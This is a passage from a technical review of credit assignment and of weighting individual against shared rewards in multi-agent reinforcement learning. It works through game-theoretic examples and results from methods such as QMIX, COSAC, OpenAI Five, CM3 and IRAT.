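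The table adapts an example from *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020), which uses payoffs of 8, −12 and 0. With those payoffs, an exact fit would find the best pair because the penalty is slightly too small to prevent it, but the paper's general point holds. Its remedy is to give less weight to errors on less promising joint actions. In the table above, halving the weight of every cell except the best one is enough, since the errors become 600 and 400 and the correct ranking then has the smaller error. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) removed the constraint, on the hypothesis that agents that mostly take the best actions they know will reach consistent choices without it.

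### Shapley-value credit

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced into game theory in 1953, divides a joint result completely among the agents. Each agent's share is the average amount it adds when the agents join one at a time, taken over every possible joining order.

Suppose Harbour and Market can each relieve the same traffic jam by changing their routes, saving 12 minutes whether one or both of them change. Riverside can save another 6 minutes by changing its own routes, but only if Harbour has changed too. All three changes together save 18 minutes.

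| Order of joining | Harbour adds | Market adds | Riverside adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour, Market, Riverside | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Harbour, Riverside, Market | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Market, Harbour, Riverside | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| Market, Riverside, Harbour | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Riverside, Harbour, Market | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Riverside, Market, Harbour | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| **Average** | **9** | **6** | **3** |

The three credits add up to 18. Difference rewards would be 6 for Harbour, 0 for Market and 6 for Riverside, because Harbour makes Market's change redundant.

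Dividing the full reward by Shapley value has two drawbacks. An exact calculation requires the result for every subset of agents, about a thousand subsets for 10 agents and a million for 20, so larger systems must instead sample orders in which agents join. Unlike difference rewards, Shapley credit is also not strictly aligned with the shared reward. When two road crews clear the same bridge, the Shapley split gives each half the credit, so a crew can gain credit by going to a bridge where it adds nothing.

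### When simple methods did just as well

Experiments in the early 2020s raised doubts about whether agents need explicit credit assignment. Rashid and colleagues compared methods on 14 StarCraft battles with up to 27 learning agents. QMIX won most often overall, but independent Q-learning, in which each agent separately learns a value function from the team reward, clearly beat COMA. They attribute this to the value-based methods reusing old data, which COMA cannot do. This suggests that how an algorithm uses data can matter more than whether it calculates credit.

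In 2020, Christian Schroeder de Witt and colleagues reported that independent PPO matched or beat leading specialised methods on many StarCraft tasks. PPO is a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. In the independent version, each agent has its own value estimate, and the method doesn't explicitly assign credit to individual agents. In 2021, Chao Yu and colleagues reported similarly strong results for MAPPO, which adds a central critic but no counterfactual baseline or value decomposition.

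*Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley, 2021) isolated the effect of sharing a reward. Two agents played Space Invaders, each receiving either its own points or the sum of both agents' points. The choice made little difference for independent learners or for two versions of MAPPO.

The variance argument predicts roughly this result. With two agents, the correlation between an agent's contribution and the team reward is still 0.71, and the agents need only about twice as many trials. The players also could not block each other, so each could do well by shooting as many aliens as possible.

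The StarCraft teams were larger, but their tasks, like Space Invaders, had features that make credit easier to learn. Agents received the standard reward throughout each battle, for damage and kills as well as victory, so they often saw the effect of an action soon after taking it. Simulated experience was also easy to generate. These findings apply to small networks playing games and are weaker evidence about teams of language models that receive one score after a long and expensive task.

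### COSAC and credit in teams of language models

*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) studies teams whose agents work in a fixed order, each seeing the earlier agents' output, and receive one score at the end. An early agent can affect that score through its own work and by changing what later agents do. COSAC estimates both effects without a critic.

1. The team completes a batch of attempts and receives one score for each.
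2. A regression fits the scores as a sum of contributions φₖ(aₖ), one for each agent's action.
3. Each agent's direct effect is the contribution of its action minus the average contribution of the actions it might have taken.
4. To find its indirect effect, the trainer lets the later agents respond again, both to the actual action and to alternatives. The regression estimates how their contributions change, so the new responses need no scoring.
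5. The sum of the two effects is the agent's advantage.

In one attempt at a science question, four agents answered A, D, D and A, and A was correct. The comparison method, MA-GRPO, gave all four the same advantage of −0.016. COSAC gave them +0.040, −0.109, −0.109 and +0.138.

Deshmukh and colleagues first varied the size of simulated teams whose members each chose among four actions. The table gives normalised regret, which measures how far the team's reward fell short of the best possible during training, so lower is better. C3, another 2026 method, measures an agent's effect by changing its action and rerunning the rest of the task.

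| Method | 2 agents | 4 agents | 6 agents | 8 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MA-GRPO (one shared advantage) | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| COSAC | 0.125 | 0.115 | 0.107 | 0.103 | 0.102 |
| C3 | 0.244 | 0.255 | 0.263 | 0.267 | 0.273 |

The shared advantage was best for two agents and about equal to COSAC for four. With ten agents, COSAC had 18% less regret than the shared advantage. That gain is modest given that the squared error of COSAC's credit was 30 times smaller than MA-GRPO's in teams of 16. C3 did badly because every method was limited to the same number of reward evaluations, and C3 used many of them on reruns. It could compare better where scoring takes few resources.

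In the next test, four small language models answered science questions under three reward structures. "Average correctness" is the fraction of agents that answer correctly. "Correct consensus" is the same fraction, except that it drops to zero if the most common answer is wrong. The third weights these two equally. All three are team rewards, so even under average correctness no agent receives a score for its own answer alone.

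| Team reward | Average during training: MA-GRPO | Average during training: COSAC | Final: MA-GRPO | Final: COSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct consensus | 0.663 | 0.721 | 0.838 | 0.910 |
| Equal blend | 0.689 | 0.747 | 0.897 | 0.925 |
| Average correctness | 0.738 | 0.757 | 0.922 | 0.903 |

COSAC learned faster in all three cases, but its lead was smallest for average correctness, where it finished slightly behind. This is surprising because average correctness is the kind of sum that COSAC's regression assumes. The differences are uncertain because most of these figures have standard errors of around 0.02 to 0.04. Each run trained a team on a single question, so the experiment measures how quickly agents settle on a good answer, not whether they become better at science.

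Another experiment trained a planner, a programmer, a reviewer and a finaliser to write short programs. COSAC reduced regret by 61% compared with MA-GRPO, but one task, converting degrees to radians, accounted for 81% of the improvement in average reward. Without that task, regret fell by 24%, and COSAC did better than MA-GRPO on three of the other nine tasks, tied on two and did worse on four. COSAC also used four times MA-GRPO's learning rate to compensate for its smaller advantage values. If the optimiser already rescaled its steps, as AdamW does, the higher rate could explain part of the gain.

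Assigning credit incorrectly can be worse than assigning none. In a two-agent game where the reward depends only on whether the two actions have the same parity, the reward cannot be written as a sum of each agent's separate contribution. COSAC's regret in this game was 0.144, compared with 0.104 for MA-GRPO. Adding a term for each pair of actions reduced COSAC's regret to 0.084, but the number of such terms grows quickly with the number of agents.

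Other recent methods estimate the counterfactual differently. According to Deshmukh and colleagues, CCPO (2026) removes an agent's contribution, for example by having a solver answer without the reasoner's notes. This shortcut depends on how the team is arranged. SHARP (2026) uses Shapley-style credit, which takes more computation per step.

### When explicit credit is worth the cost

The number of agents is the clearest guide to whether explicit credit assignment will help. With two agents, the shared reward was enough in both Space Invaders and the COSAC simulations, while COSAC's advantage grew steadily from six agents upwards. The number at which explicit credit starts to help will vary, since a few agents with large effects are easier to tell apart than many with small ones. Explicit credit also adds little if the trainer can test an agent's alternative actions while holding the other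 agents' actions fixed.

Sparse rewards strengthen the case for explicit credit assignment, as long as the team sometimes succeeds. When successes are rare, each one is valuable evidence, and rewarding every agent equally wastes some of it. If the team never succeeds, every score is the same and no method can divide it usefully, so the team first needs better exploration or intermediate rewards.

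When the reward is delayed, more actions share credit for it. If ten agents each make 20 equally important decisions before a single final score, the score combines 200 contributions, and its correlation with any one of them falls to about 0.07. The trainer must then work out which of each agent's decisions mattered, as well as divide credit among the agents. COMA's critic can address this by predicting returns from each intermediate situation. COSAC covers only a single pass through the team, and Deshmukh and colleagues leave tasks with repeated rounds to later work.

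## How much weight to give individual and shared rewards

Designers often train each agent on a weighted sum, α · r_ind + (1 − α) · r_share, to combine the clearer signal of an individual reward with the common goal of a shared one. CityNav uses such a sum but does not report α. The weight determines which joint choices are equilibria and affects how easily an agent can detect the results of its own actions, and a value that suits one purpose can be wrong for the other.

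### Thresholds in a prisoner's dilemma

Take a prisoner's dilemma in which two agents each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Let the shared reward be the average of the two payoffs.

| An agent's choice | Individual reward | Shared reward | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with a cooperator | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Defects against a cooperator | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 + 2.5α |
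| Cooperates with a defector | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 − 2.5α |
| Defects against a defector | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating gives a higher reward than defecting if 3 exceeds 2.5 + 2.5α, which means α is below 0.2. Against a defector, it gives a higher reward if 2.5 − 2.5α exceeds 1, which means α is below 0.6. Therefore, whatever the other agent does, cooperating is better when α is below 0.2 and defecting is better when α is above 0.6. Between these values, each agent does best by doing the opposite of the other.

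In that middle range, one agent can cooperate while the other defects, for a total reward of 5, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection. The agents have to settle which of them cooperates. If they cannot, perhaps because they run the same policy, each cooperates at equilibrium with probability 1.5 − 2.5α. At α = 0.4, that probability is 0.5 and the average total is 4.5.

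The lower threshold follows from a general condition in Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020), *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the agents are at the best joint choice, and one of them could gain g in individual reward by deviating, which would lower the shared reward by L. Deviating does not pay if

α < L / (L + g)

In the prisoner's dilemma, g is 2 and L is 0.5, which gives 0.2.

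If the shared reward is an average, the threshold for α can shrink quickly as the group grows. In the public goods game with a doubling pot, a player in a group of four who withholds one point gains half a point and lowers the group's average by a quarter of a point, so everyone contributes if α is below 1/3. In a group of 64, withholding one point gains the player 0.97 points and lowers the average by only 1/64, so α has to be below 0.016.

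Another measure of the same threshold is the "selfishness level", from *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011). It is the smallest multiple of the total payoff that a designer must add to each player's own payoff to make a best joint outcome an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, adding β times the total gives 3 + 6β for cooperating with a cooperator and 5 + 5β for defecting against one. These are equal at β = 2, which gives the total twice the weight of the agent's own payoff, as a mixture with α = 0.2 does. Apt and Schäfer show that the selfishness level is unrelated to the price of anarchy, so a game can lose much of the possible total payoff at equilibrium yet need only a small change in incentives, or the reverse.

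*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) calculates the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep, with the rest going to the others, while cooperation is still its best choice whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma this share is 60%, because a lone defector then keeps 3 of its 5 points, no more than it would get from mutual cooperation. In the 64-player public goods game it is about 3%. According to the paper, some dilemmas with many participants require them to share almost everything, while others get no harder to resolve as the group grows, if the agents can direct their transfers to the right recipients.

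### When caring more about others makes the worst case worse

Setting α to zero would satisfy all these conditions. But the conditions guarantee only that a good outcome is an equilibrium, and agents may settle on a bad equilibrium instead.

Caragiannis and colleagues proved that in some routing games the worst equilibrium gets worse as drivers give more weight to everyone's total travel time. *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2014) extended the result and compared it with other kinds of games. The table gives the paper's bounds on the total cost at equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost, for linear delays.

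| Game and equilibrium | α = 1 (selfish) | α = 0.5 | α = 0 (fully shared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few large drivers, worst equilibrium | 2.50 | 2.80 | 3.00 |
| A few large drivers, best equilibrium | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| A few large drivers who each choose one road from the same list, worst equilibrium | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| Many tiny drivers, worst equilibrium | 1.33 | 1.07 | 1.00 |

The limit in the first row is (9 − 4α)/(3 − α), and Chen and colleagues show that some networks reach it. Their example has three drivers, each with a main road that takes 2x minutes when x cars are on it and a side road that takes x minutes. A driver's short route uses their own two roads. The long route uses both of the other drivers' main roads and one of their side roads, a different one for each driver. Each trip lasts 3 minutes if everyone takes the short route, but 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 minutes if everyone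 takes the long route, because each main road then carries two cars.

Suppose all three drivers are on their long routes and one considers switching. Its own trip would fall from 9 minutes to 8, but another driver's would rise from 9 to 10, so the total would stay at 27. A driver rewarded only for its own trip time would switch. The other two would then gain by switching too, and every trip would take 3 minutes. A driver rewarded for the total has no reason to switch first, so staying on the long routes is an equilibrium, even though trips take three times as long as necessary.

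Chen and colleagues explain that one driver's switch can affect many others, and that more arrangements are stable when drivers count those effects. The additional equilibria can be better or worse than those reached by selfish drivers, which is why the best case in the table improves and the worst case gets worse.

The worst case may be rare in practice. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (Igal Milchtaich, 2012) shows that two players who care slightly about each other's payoffs can both end up worse off than two selfish players, but only at an unstable equilibrium. Roughly, this is one that a small disturbance would upset. At a stable equilibrium, gradually increasing the weight on others' payoffs never lowers the total payoff. The three-driver jam is fragile in this sense. If one driver switches while exploring, the total stays at 27, but a second driver can then cut it to 21.

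Other traps are harder to escape. Under a fully shared reward, the two road crews in the earlier example can get stuck at a poor plan, because either would lower the total by moving alone. Individual rewards that split the credit for a road both crews clear remove this trap, and a mixed reward can do the same while giving them only part of the weight. If crew 2 moves to the bridge, its individual reward rises by 4.5 hours and the city loses 1 hour. Crew 2 therefore moves if 4.5α exceeds 1 − α, where α is the weight on individual reward, so α must be above about 0.18. A modest individual weight is thus enough to make the best plan the only equilibrium.

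No value of the mixing weight α solves a pure coordination problem. Suppose ten drivers choose at random among ten identical roads, and each road takes x minutes with x cars on it. Their total travel time averages 19 minutes, compared with 10 when each driver takes a different road. Random choice is an equilibrium at every α because no driver expects to do better on any particular road. The improvements in the third row of the table therefore apply only when each driver settles on one road.

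Mixing individual and shared rewards can leave agents without a stable set of choices. Hoefer and Skopalik found in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* that when drivers weigh their own costs against social costs, there is often no equilibrium in which every driver keeps to one route, although this problem does not arise when delays increase linearly with traffic. Without such an equilibrium, learning agents could keep switching indefinitely.

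### Experiments in which some self-interest helped

In Cleanup, a simulated social dilemma, agents share a river and an orchard. Picking an apple earns one point. Apples grow only if the river is clean, and cleaning it earns nothing. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, divided six agents into three teams of two. Each agent's reward combined its own points, its team's average and the average of all six agents. The researchers tested 21 combinations of weights, with eight training runs for each. These are four of them:

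| Weight on own points | Weight on team average | Weight on average of all six | Mean reward per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 230.3 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 305.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 299.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 249.8 |

Purely individual rewards did worst of all 21 reward mixes. A mix of 80% shared and 20% individual reward had a mean score 33% higher than fully shared reward. The means are comparable because sharing redistributes points without changing the total.

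Under the fully shared reward, four agents typically cleaned the river and only two picked apples, collecting just over 700 each. When a fifth of the reward was individual, two cleaned and four picked about 600 apples each. Radke and colleagues explain that the cleaners already received so much reward under full sharing that they had little incentive to learn to pick. The individual component also makes picking easier to learn, because it raises an apple's value to its picker from 1/6 of a point to 0.2 + 0.8/6, or 1/3 of a point.

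Four agents picking 600 apples each would give a mean of 400, well above 305.5, so some runs probably did much worse than the typical one. The agents also learned independently, without a method such as COMA to separate each agent's contribution. Better credit assignment might have produced the same division of labour under a fully shared reward.

The benefit did not appear in a second game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 25 agents. Fully shared rewards already led every agent to cooperate, which is the best possible result. Cooperating here is a single action and does not require agents to take different roles.

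Sharing rewards within a small group can also strengthen the signal. In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022), six agents did better in Cleanup when split into two teams of three or three teams of two than when all six shared rewards. The same paper shows that equilibrium thresholds don't always predict what agents learn to do. In its prisoner's dilemma experiments with 30 agents, teams cooperated widely in all twelve set-ups where the benefit of cooperation was at least five times its cost, even though defection was the better choice in seven of them.

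Durugkar and colleagues instead based each agent's individual reward on how closely it followed its own preferred way of acting. In one test, four predators had to surround a prey on a 10 by 10 grid. In the other, four agents each played one of twelve notes, and only 48 of the 20,736 possible combinations were valid chords. An automated search looked for the best mixing weight for each agent.

| Task | Best individual weights (α) for the four agents | Training runs in the search | Result |
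|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | 0.85, 0.91, 0.81, 0.65 | 34 | Caught the prey in 17.7 steps on average, less than half the time of the strongest baseline |
| Chords | 0.02, 0.31, 0.05, 0.51 | 29 | More than three times the score with a fully shared reward |

The best weight on the individual reward ranged from 2% to 91%, so neither task is much of a guide to the right weight for another. The individual reward probably helped the predators because it carried useful knowledge. Three of the four available preferences came from existing strategies that could already catch the prey, whereas the shared reward arrived only at the end of a hunt. But some individual weight also helped predators that preferred random actions, though they did worse overall, so useful knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. Durugkar and colleagues point out that their equilibrium analysis does not predict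 a gain, only that a suitable individual weight need not do harm.

In both studies, individual reward seems to help by improving what agents learn. Neither study gives a reason to add it when a team already learns well from the shared reward.

### Alternatives to one fixed weight

Sheikh and Bölöni (2020), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Combined Individual and Team Reward*, argue against adding the individual and team rewards before learning. In their experience, training on the sum can swing between the two goals, especially if one reward is rare and the other arrives at every step. Finding a good weight α also takes many long training runs.

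DE-MADDPG trains two kinds of critic. A global critic takes all the agents' observations and actions as input and predicts the team reward. Each agent also has a local critic, which takes only that agent's observations and actions and predicts its individual reward. Each agent updates its policy using the sum of the two critics' gradients.

DE-MADDPG was tested on four simulated bodyguards protecting a person in a crowd. The team reward penalised threats to that person, and the individual reward penalised a guard for standing too close or too far away. In three of four settings, DE-MADDPG cut the team penalty by 17% to 22% and the individual penalty by at least 79%, compared with a similar method trained on a weighted sum of the two rewards. In the fourth, the team penalty was close to zero for every method. The paper's headline improvement of at least 50% also depends on changes to how the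 critics estimate value and how training reuses old data.

Separate critics make each reward easier to predict, but the designer still has to choose how to weight the rewards. Adding the gradients with equal weight has the same objective as setting α = 0.5. If the designer multiplied the threat values by ten, the team reward would still count ten times as much.

Agents can also learn how much of their reward to share and with whom. *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Yi, Li and colleagues, introduces LToS, which gives each agent two policies. The first sets what fraction of its reward the agent keeps and what fraction it gives each neighbour. These fractions add up to one, so sharing redistributes reward without changing the total. This policy is trained to increase the total reward that all agents earn, while the second chooses actions to maximise what the agent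 keeps and receives from its neighbours.

The earlier diversion saves Market 5 minutes and delays Riverside by 8. If Riverside passes a fraction s of its reward to Market, and Market keeps all of its own, Market's gain from the diversion is 5 − 8s, so Market loses from it once s exceeds 0.625. Learned fractions could be high between these two districts and near zero between districts that barely affect each other, which a single α doesn't allow. But LToS allows sharing only between neighbours, so more distant effects influence an agent only indirectly.

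Yi and colleagues tested LToS on a corridor version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents could both head for a nearby goal in the middle, where only one would win, or each walk to a more distant goal at its own end. Agents trained on individual rewards both went for the middle and earned about 0.5 each. LToS agents learned to go to opposite ends and earned close to 1 each. Agents with fixed sharing weights also learned to do this, but took longer.

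Two papers from 2026 give agents different priorities among several objectives, such as speed and safety. *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, June 2026) describes two self-driving cars at a junction without signals. They may collide if both strongly prefer speed, and they both wait if both strongly prefer safety. They do better if one prioritizes yielding and the other prioritizes getting through. Equal weights create a similar difficulty in the middle range of the prisoner's dilemma, where each agent should do the opposite of the other but nothing determines which should do what.

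In PCMA, a method from Wang and colleagues, each agent has a planner that sets the agent's priorities based on what it observes. Training rewards the planners for team performance and for choosing priorities that differ from those of other agents. Wang and colleagues prove that this diversity makes the team's result improve faster, assuming that each agent's priorities differ from the average in a direction that helps the team. The proof depends heavily on that assumption, since priorities could just as well differ in unhelpful ways. PCMA lets agents choose their objectives, but it keeps a fixed weight between the team and individual signals, so α still has to be chosen.

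*Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xia and Herrmann, 2026) uses one fixed set of team priorities to evaluate the whole system. Each agent also has its own priorities, which training adjusts according to how the resulting policy updates affect later team performance. This lets one agent concentrate on safety and another on speed without changing the standard for the team. In simulations with simple moving particles, the method found better trade-offs between objectives than the alternatives, and it did best when agents could change their priorities as the situation changed.

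### Putting both rewards on comparable scales

A value of α means little without the units of both rewards. Suppose a designer measures both in minutes and sets α to 0.5. If the designer then switches the individual reward to seconds, its values become 60 times larger, and α must drop to about 0.016 to keep the same balance.

The thresholds for α also depend on whether the shared reward is the average or the total payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, switching from the average to the total moves the thresholds from 0.2 and 0.6 to 0.33 and 0.75. In the public goods game with 64 players, the highest α that still makes everyone contribute rises from 0.016 to 0.51. Results from different papers are therefore hard to compare by α alone.

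A reward's influence depends on how much it changes when an agent changes its action. A shared reward of 1,000 that varies by 1 has less influence than an individual reward of 10 that varies by 5, because constants cancel out when the agent compares actions. In the CityNav example, a path saves the agent's own car 100 seconds but raises average travel time by about 4 seconds. The agent rejects that path only if α, the weight on its individual reward, is below about 0.04.

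Dividing each reward by its standard deviation across a sample of alternative actions gives both rewards a similar influence on learning at α = 0.5. However, the division discards information about how much the choice of action matters, as it does in GRPO. Other agents may also cause much of the variation in a shared reward, in which case the division shrinks the part that the agent controls.

A safer approach is to express both rewards in the units of the global objective, such as total vehicle-minutes, and then try several values of α. The designer should compare the trained systems on the global objective, because the mixed reward changes with α and its scores can't be compared across values. Durugkar and colleagues needed about 30 training runs per task for such a search, which is feasible for small simulated games but could be too expensive for a team of language models.

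## Training on individual rewards first and a shared reward second

Agents can also learn from individual rewards until they are competent at their own tasks, and then from a shared reward. CityNav's introduction describes this order, although its equations contain only a weighted sum of the two rewards.

The argument for training on individual rewards first depends on three assumptions. Individual rewards must give each agent a clearer signal, the skills learned from them must carry over to the second phase, and the shared reward must then correct any selfish behavior. Each assumption holds in some tasks but not others, and the third fails even in a game with two agents and two actions.

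### Clearer signals early in training

OpenAI Five, a team of five neural-network players, beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. Each player controls one hero, and the five try to destroy the other team's base. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a setting called "team spirit", written τ, that determines how much of its reward each hero shares:

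rᵢ = (1 − τ) · ρᵢ + τ · ρ̄

Here ρᵢ is the hero's own reward and ρ̄ is the average over the team, so τ equals 1 − α, the weight on the shared reward. The researchers ultimately wanted τ = 1, but they started with a lower value because it reduced the variance of the policy gradient early in training and gave each hero clearer feedback on its own fighting skills.

If the five heroes' own rewards are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between a hero's own reward and the reward it learns from is 0.99 at τ = 0.3, 0.75 at τ = 0.8 and 0.45 at τ = 1. Keeping a fifth of the weight on individual reward (τ = 0.8) therefore preserves much of the signal from the hero's own reward.

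In the original ten-month training run, τ rose from 0.3 to 1. The researchers later trained a second version, Rerun, from scratch over two months. They again started τ at 0.3, and on day 13 they began raising it to 0.8 over a day or two. They had planned to continue to 1, but Rerun matched the original's skill before then and eventually won more than 98% of its games against it. Rerun therefore never trained on a fully shared reward. Neither version ever trained on purely individual rewards, because every hero received some rewards, such as those for winning and for destroying towers, whatever the value of τ.

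Berner and colleagues also compared constant values of τ in smaller runs of about a week. They rated skill on a scale where random play scores 0 and the version that beat the champions scores 254. Heroes with τ = 0 improved fastest below a rating of 125, but τ = 0.5 was ahead by 150 and 175. This supports the claim that individual rewards help early in training and that the benefit fades. But the runs stopped far short of championship level, and the researchers only hypothesize that full sharing is best later. The runs also didn't test a rising τ, so holding τ at 0.5 throughout might have worked as well as raising it.

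Individual rewards give no such help with actions that mainly benefit someone else, as the next set of experiments shows.

### Learning alone before learning together

*CM3* (Yang, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2018) gives another reason to teach individual skills first: better skills lead agents into the situations where cooperation matters. Cars that cannot yet head for the correct lane rarely reach the point where two of them must make room for each other, so they get little practice at cooperating.

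CM3 trains in two stages. In the first, an agent learns alone to reach its own goals. In the second, copies of that agent share an environment, each with its own goal, and training maximises the sum of all their rewards. The second stage also adds a network module for observing the other agents and connects it to the network from the first stage.

The second stage also uses a "credit function", Qₙ(s, aₘ), which estimates the return agent n can expect when agent m takes action aₘ. For example, if the Market agent diverts traffic into Riverside, the function gives separate estimates of the effect on Market's goal and on Riverside's. The trainer can then add up these effects without inferring each one from a single total.

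Yang and colleagues compared CM3 with COMA, QMIX and independent learners that received individual rewards. The results differed by task:

- In navigation tasks, where agents have to get past each other to reach their targets, 1,000 solo episodes saved more than 15,000 episodes compared with independent learners. The independent learners eventually did equally well.
- In a version of checkers where each agent has to clear a path for the other, CM3 reached the best possible score 10,000 episodes sooner than COMA and QMIX, after 5,000 solo episodes. Independent learners did worst, because clearing a path brings no immediate individual reward.
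- In a SUMO simulation where cars have to swap lanes, cars trained with CM3 or QMIX learned to merge. Cars trained with COMA or independently kept driving straight ahead.

When the researchers removed the solo stage, learning was slower and less stable. When they instead removed the credit function, agents quickly learned to reach their own goals but often collided and could not keep cooperating. Individual skills therefore helped, but the shared stage still needed a good way to assign credit.

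These results don't isolate the effect of reward order, because the solo stage also removes the other agents and trains a smaller network. Much of the benefit could come from learning in a simpler environment. An agent that trains alone also can't learn to block or exploit others, so CM3's results provide little evidence about whether a shared reward can correct such habits.

### Forgetting after an abrupt switch

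Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested a change of reward more directly. In Transfer, one of their comparison methods, the same agents learn from individual rewards and then switch abruptly to a team reward. The switch came halfway through training in most tasks and after 20 million of the 50 million steps in football.

| Task | What the individual reward encourages | Result of switching to the team reward |
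|---|---|---|
| Predator–prey | Approaching and hitting prey | Agents gradually lost their skills |
| Spread | Approaching undiscovered landmarks | No useful policy |
| Attack | Approaching a target without colliding | No useful policy |
| Football | Passing, shooting and keeping the ball | Scoring improved |

In predator–prey, the team earns its reward only when at least two predators hit the same prey. After the switch to this reward, the predators' performance fell towards that of agents trained on the team reward alone, which had learned almost nothing. Agents that kept learning from individual rewards did better. Wang and colleagues explain that the team reward was too rare to maintain the earlier skills.

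In Attack, the individual reward penalises collisions, but the team cannot succeed without them. Three agents must reach a target at the same moment, and the target is much smaller than they are, so they have to collide.

The encouraging results came from football. Agents trained only on individual rewards scored fewer goals after about 15 million steps, apparently because they had found ways to earn those rewards without scoring. Switching to the team reward reversed this kind of drift away from scoring. However, agents trained on the team reward from the start were also among the top scorers by the end, although they took much longer to improve.

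GRPO could cause forgetting in another way. If every answer in a group receives the same shared reward, subtracting the group's mean reward leaves zero, so only the KL penalty still affects training, and it pulls the model towards its reference model. If the reference is the model from before the first phase, training would undo what the agents had learned. Using the model from the end of the first phase as the reference would avoid this.

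### IRAT's gradual hand-over

Wang and colleagues' own method, IRAT, avoids an abrupt switch by keeping two policies for each agent. The individual policy acts in the simulation and learns from the individual reward. The team policy learns from the team reward using the same experience, with a correction because the individual policy produced it.

Two penalties limit how far the individual and team policies can differ. Early in training, the first keeps the team policy close to the individual policy, so that the team policy learns basic skills. This penalty fades during training, while the second grows and pulls the individual policy towards the team policy, so the agents spend more time in situations where the team can succeed. After training, only the team policy is used.

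IRAT earned more team reward than the alternatives in predator–prey, Spread and Attack. In football it reached six goals a game within 5 million steps, while the other methods took at least 20 million. Its final football score was about the same as with the team reward alone, so the individual rewards mainly sped up learning in that game.

In a predator–prey ablation, removing both penalties let the two policies drift apart and made the agents less cooperative. Restoring the penalty that pulls the individual policy toward the team policy kept the agents cooperating, while the penalty that pulls the team policy toward the individual policy made little difference. In this task, then, the team policy's continued guidance of exploration mattered more than its initial copying of individual skills. That might not hold in Attack, where the individual and shared rewards conflict.

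IRAT removes the mixing weight α, but the designer has to choose how quickly each penalty fades or grows. Wang and colleagues used different schedules for different tasks.

### A selfish habit that a shared reward cannot correct

In the stag hunt game, two agents each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. An agent that hunts a hare earns 3, whatever the other agent does. If both hunt the stag, each earns 4, but an agent that hunts it alone earns nothing. The shared reward is the average of the two payoffs.

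| An agent's choice | Individual reward | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hunts stag, and so does the other | 4 | 4 |
| Hunts stag alone | 0 | 1.5 |
| Hunts hare while the other hunts stag | 3 | 1.5 |
| Hunts hare, and so does the other | 3 | 3 |

Let p be the probability that the other agent hunts stag. With individual rewards, stag is better if 4p exceeds 3, so p must be above 0.75. With shared rewards, stag is better if

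4p + 1.5(1 − p) > 1.5p + 3(1 − p)

which requires p to be above 0.375.

Suppose both agents start out equally likely to hunt stag or hare. With the shared reward, stag is worth 2.75 on average and hare 2.25, so both learn to hunt stag. With individual rewards, stag is worth 2 on average and hare 3, so both learn to hunt hare. As each agent hunts hare more often, stag also becomes less attractive to the other.

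If the trainer switches to the shared reward, both agents keep hunting hare. An agent that tries stag alone lowers the average from 3 to 1.5, so training discourages the attempt. The agents earn a total of 6 instead of 8, even though their rewards are now identical.

The outcome is different in the prisoner's dilemma, because one of two defectors can raise the shared reward from 1 to 2.5 by cooperating alone. A second phase can undo selfish behavior when agents can raise the shared reward by changing one at a time, but not when they have to change together.

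The next table compares training schedules by the two agents' total payoff at the end of training, assuming that the agents start at even odds and converge in each phase.

| Training | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Individual only | 2 | 6 |
| Shared only | 6 | 8 |
| Fixed mix, α = 0.1 | 6 | 8 |
| Individual, then shared | 6 | 6 |
| Shared, then individual | 2 | 8 |

The reverse order works in the stag hunt because individual rewards also favour stag once both agents hunt it. It fails in the prisoner's dilemma because the agents return to defecting in the individual phase. Training on the shared reward alone does at least as well as any other schedule in both games, but the table leaves out learning speed, which is the main reason to start with individual rewards.

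Training each agent alone first, as CM3 does, would not avoid the trap. With no partner, hunting stag always earns nothing, so the agent would learn to hunt hare.

### When and how fast to switch

During the individual phase, the agents gradually hunt stag less often. If the phase ends while each agent still hunts stag 45% of the time, training on the shared reward leads both back to hunting stag, but if the figure has fallen to 30%, both end up hunting hare. A shorter first phase can therefore give a better final result, even if the agents are less skilled when it ends.

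With a mixed reward, stag is better when

p > 0.375 · (1 + α)

If the agents start at even odds, a fixed mix leads them to hunt stag when α is below one third. Gradually switching from individual to shared reward lowers the threshold that p must exceed for them to learn to hunt stag. The switch works if the threshold drops below p before p falls too far. Once both agents reliably hunt hare, changing the reward slowly has no advantage over changing it at once.

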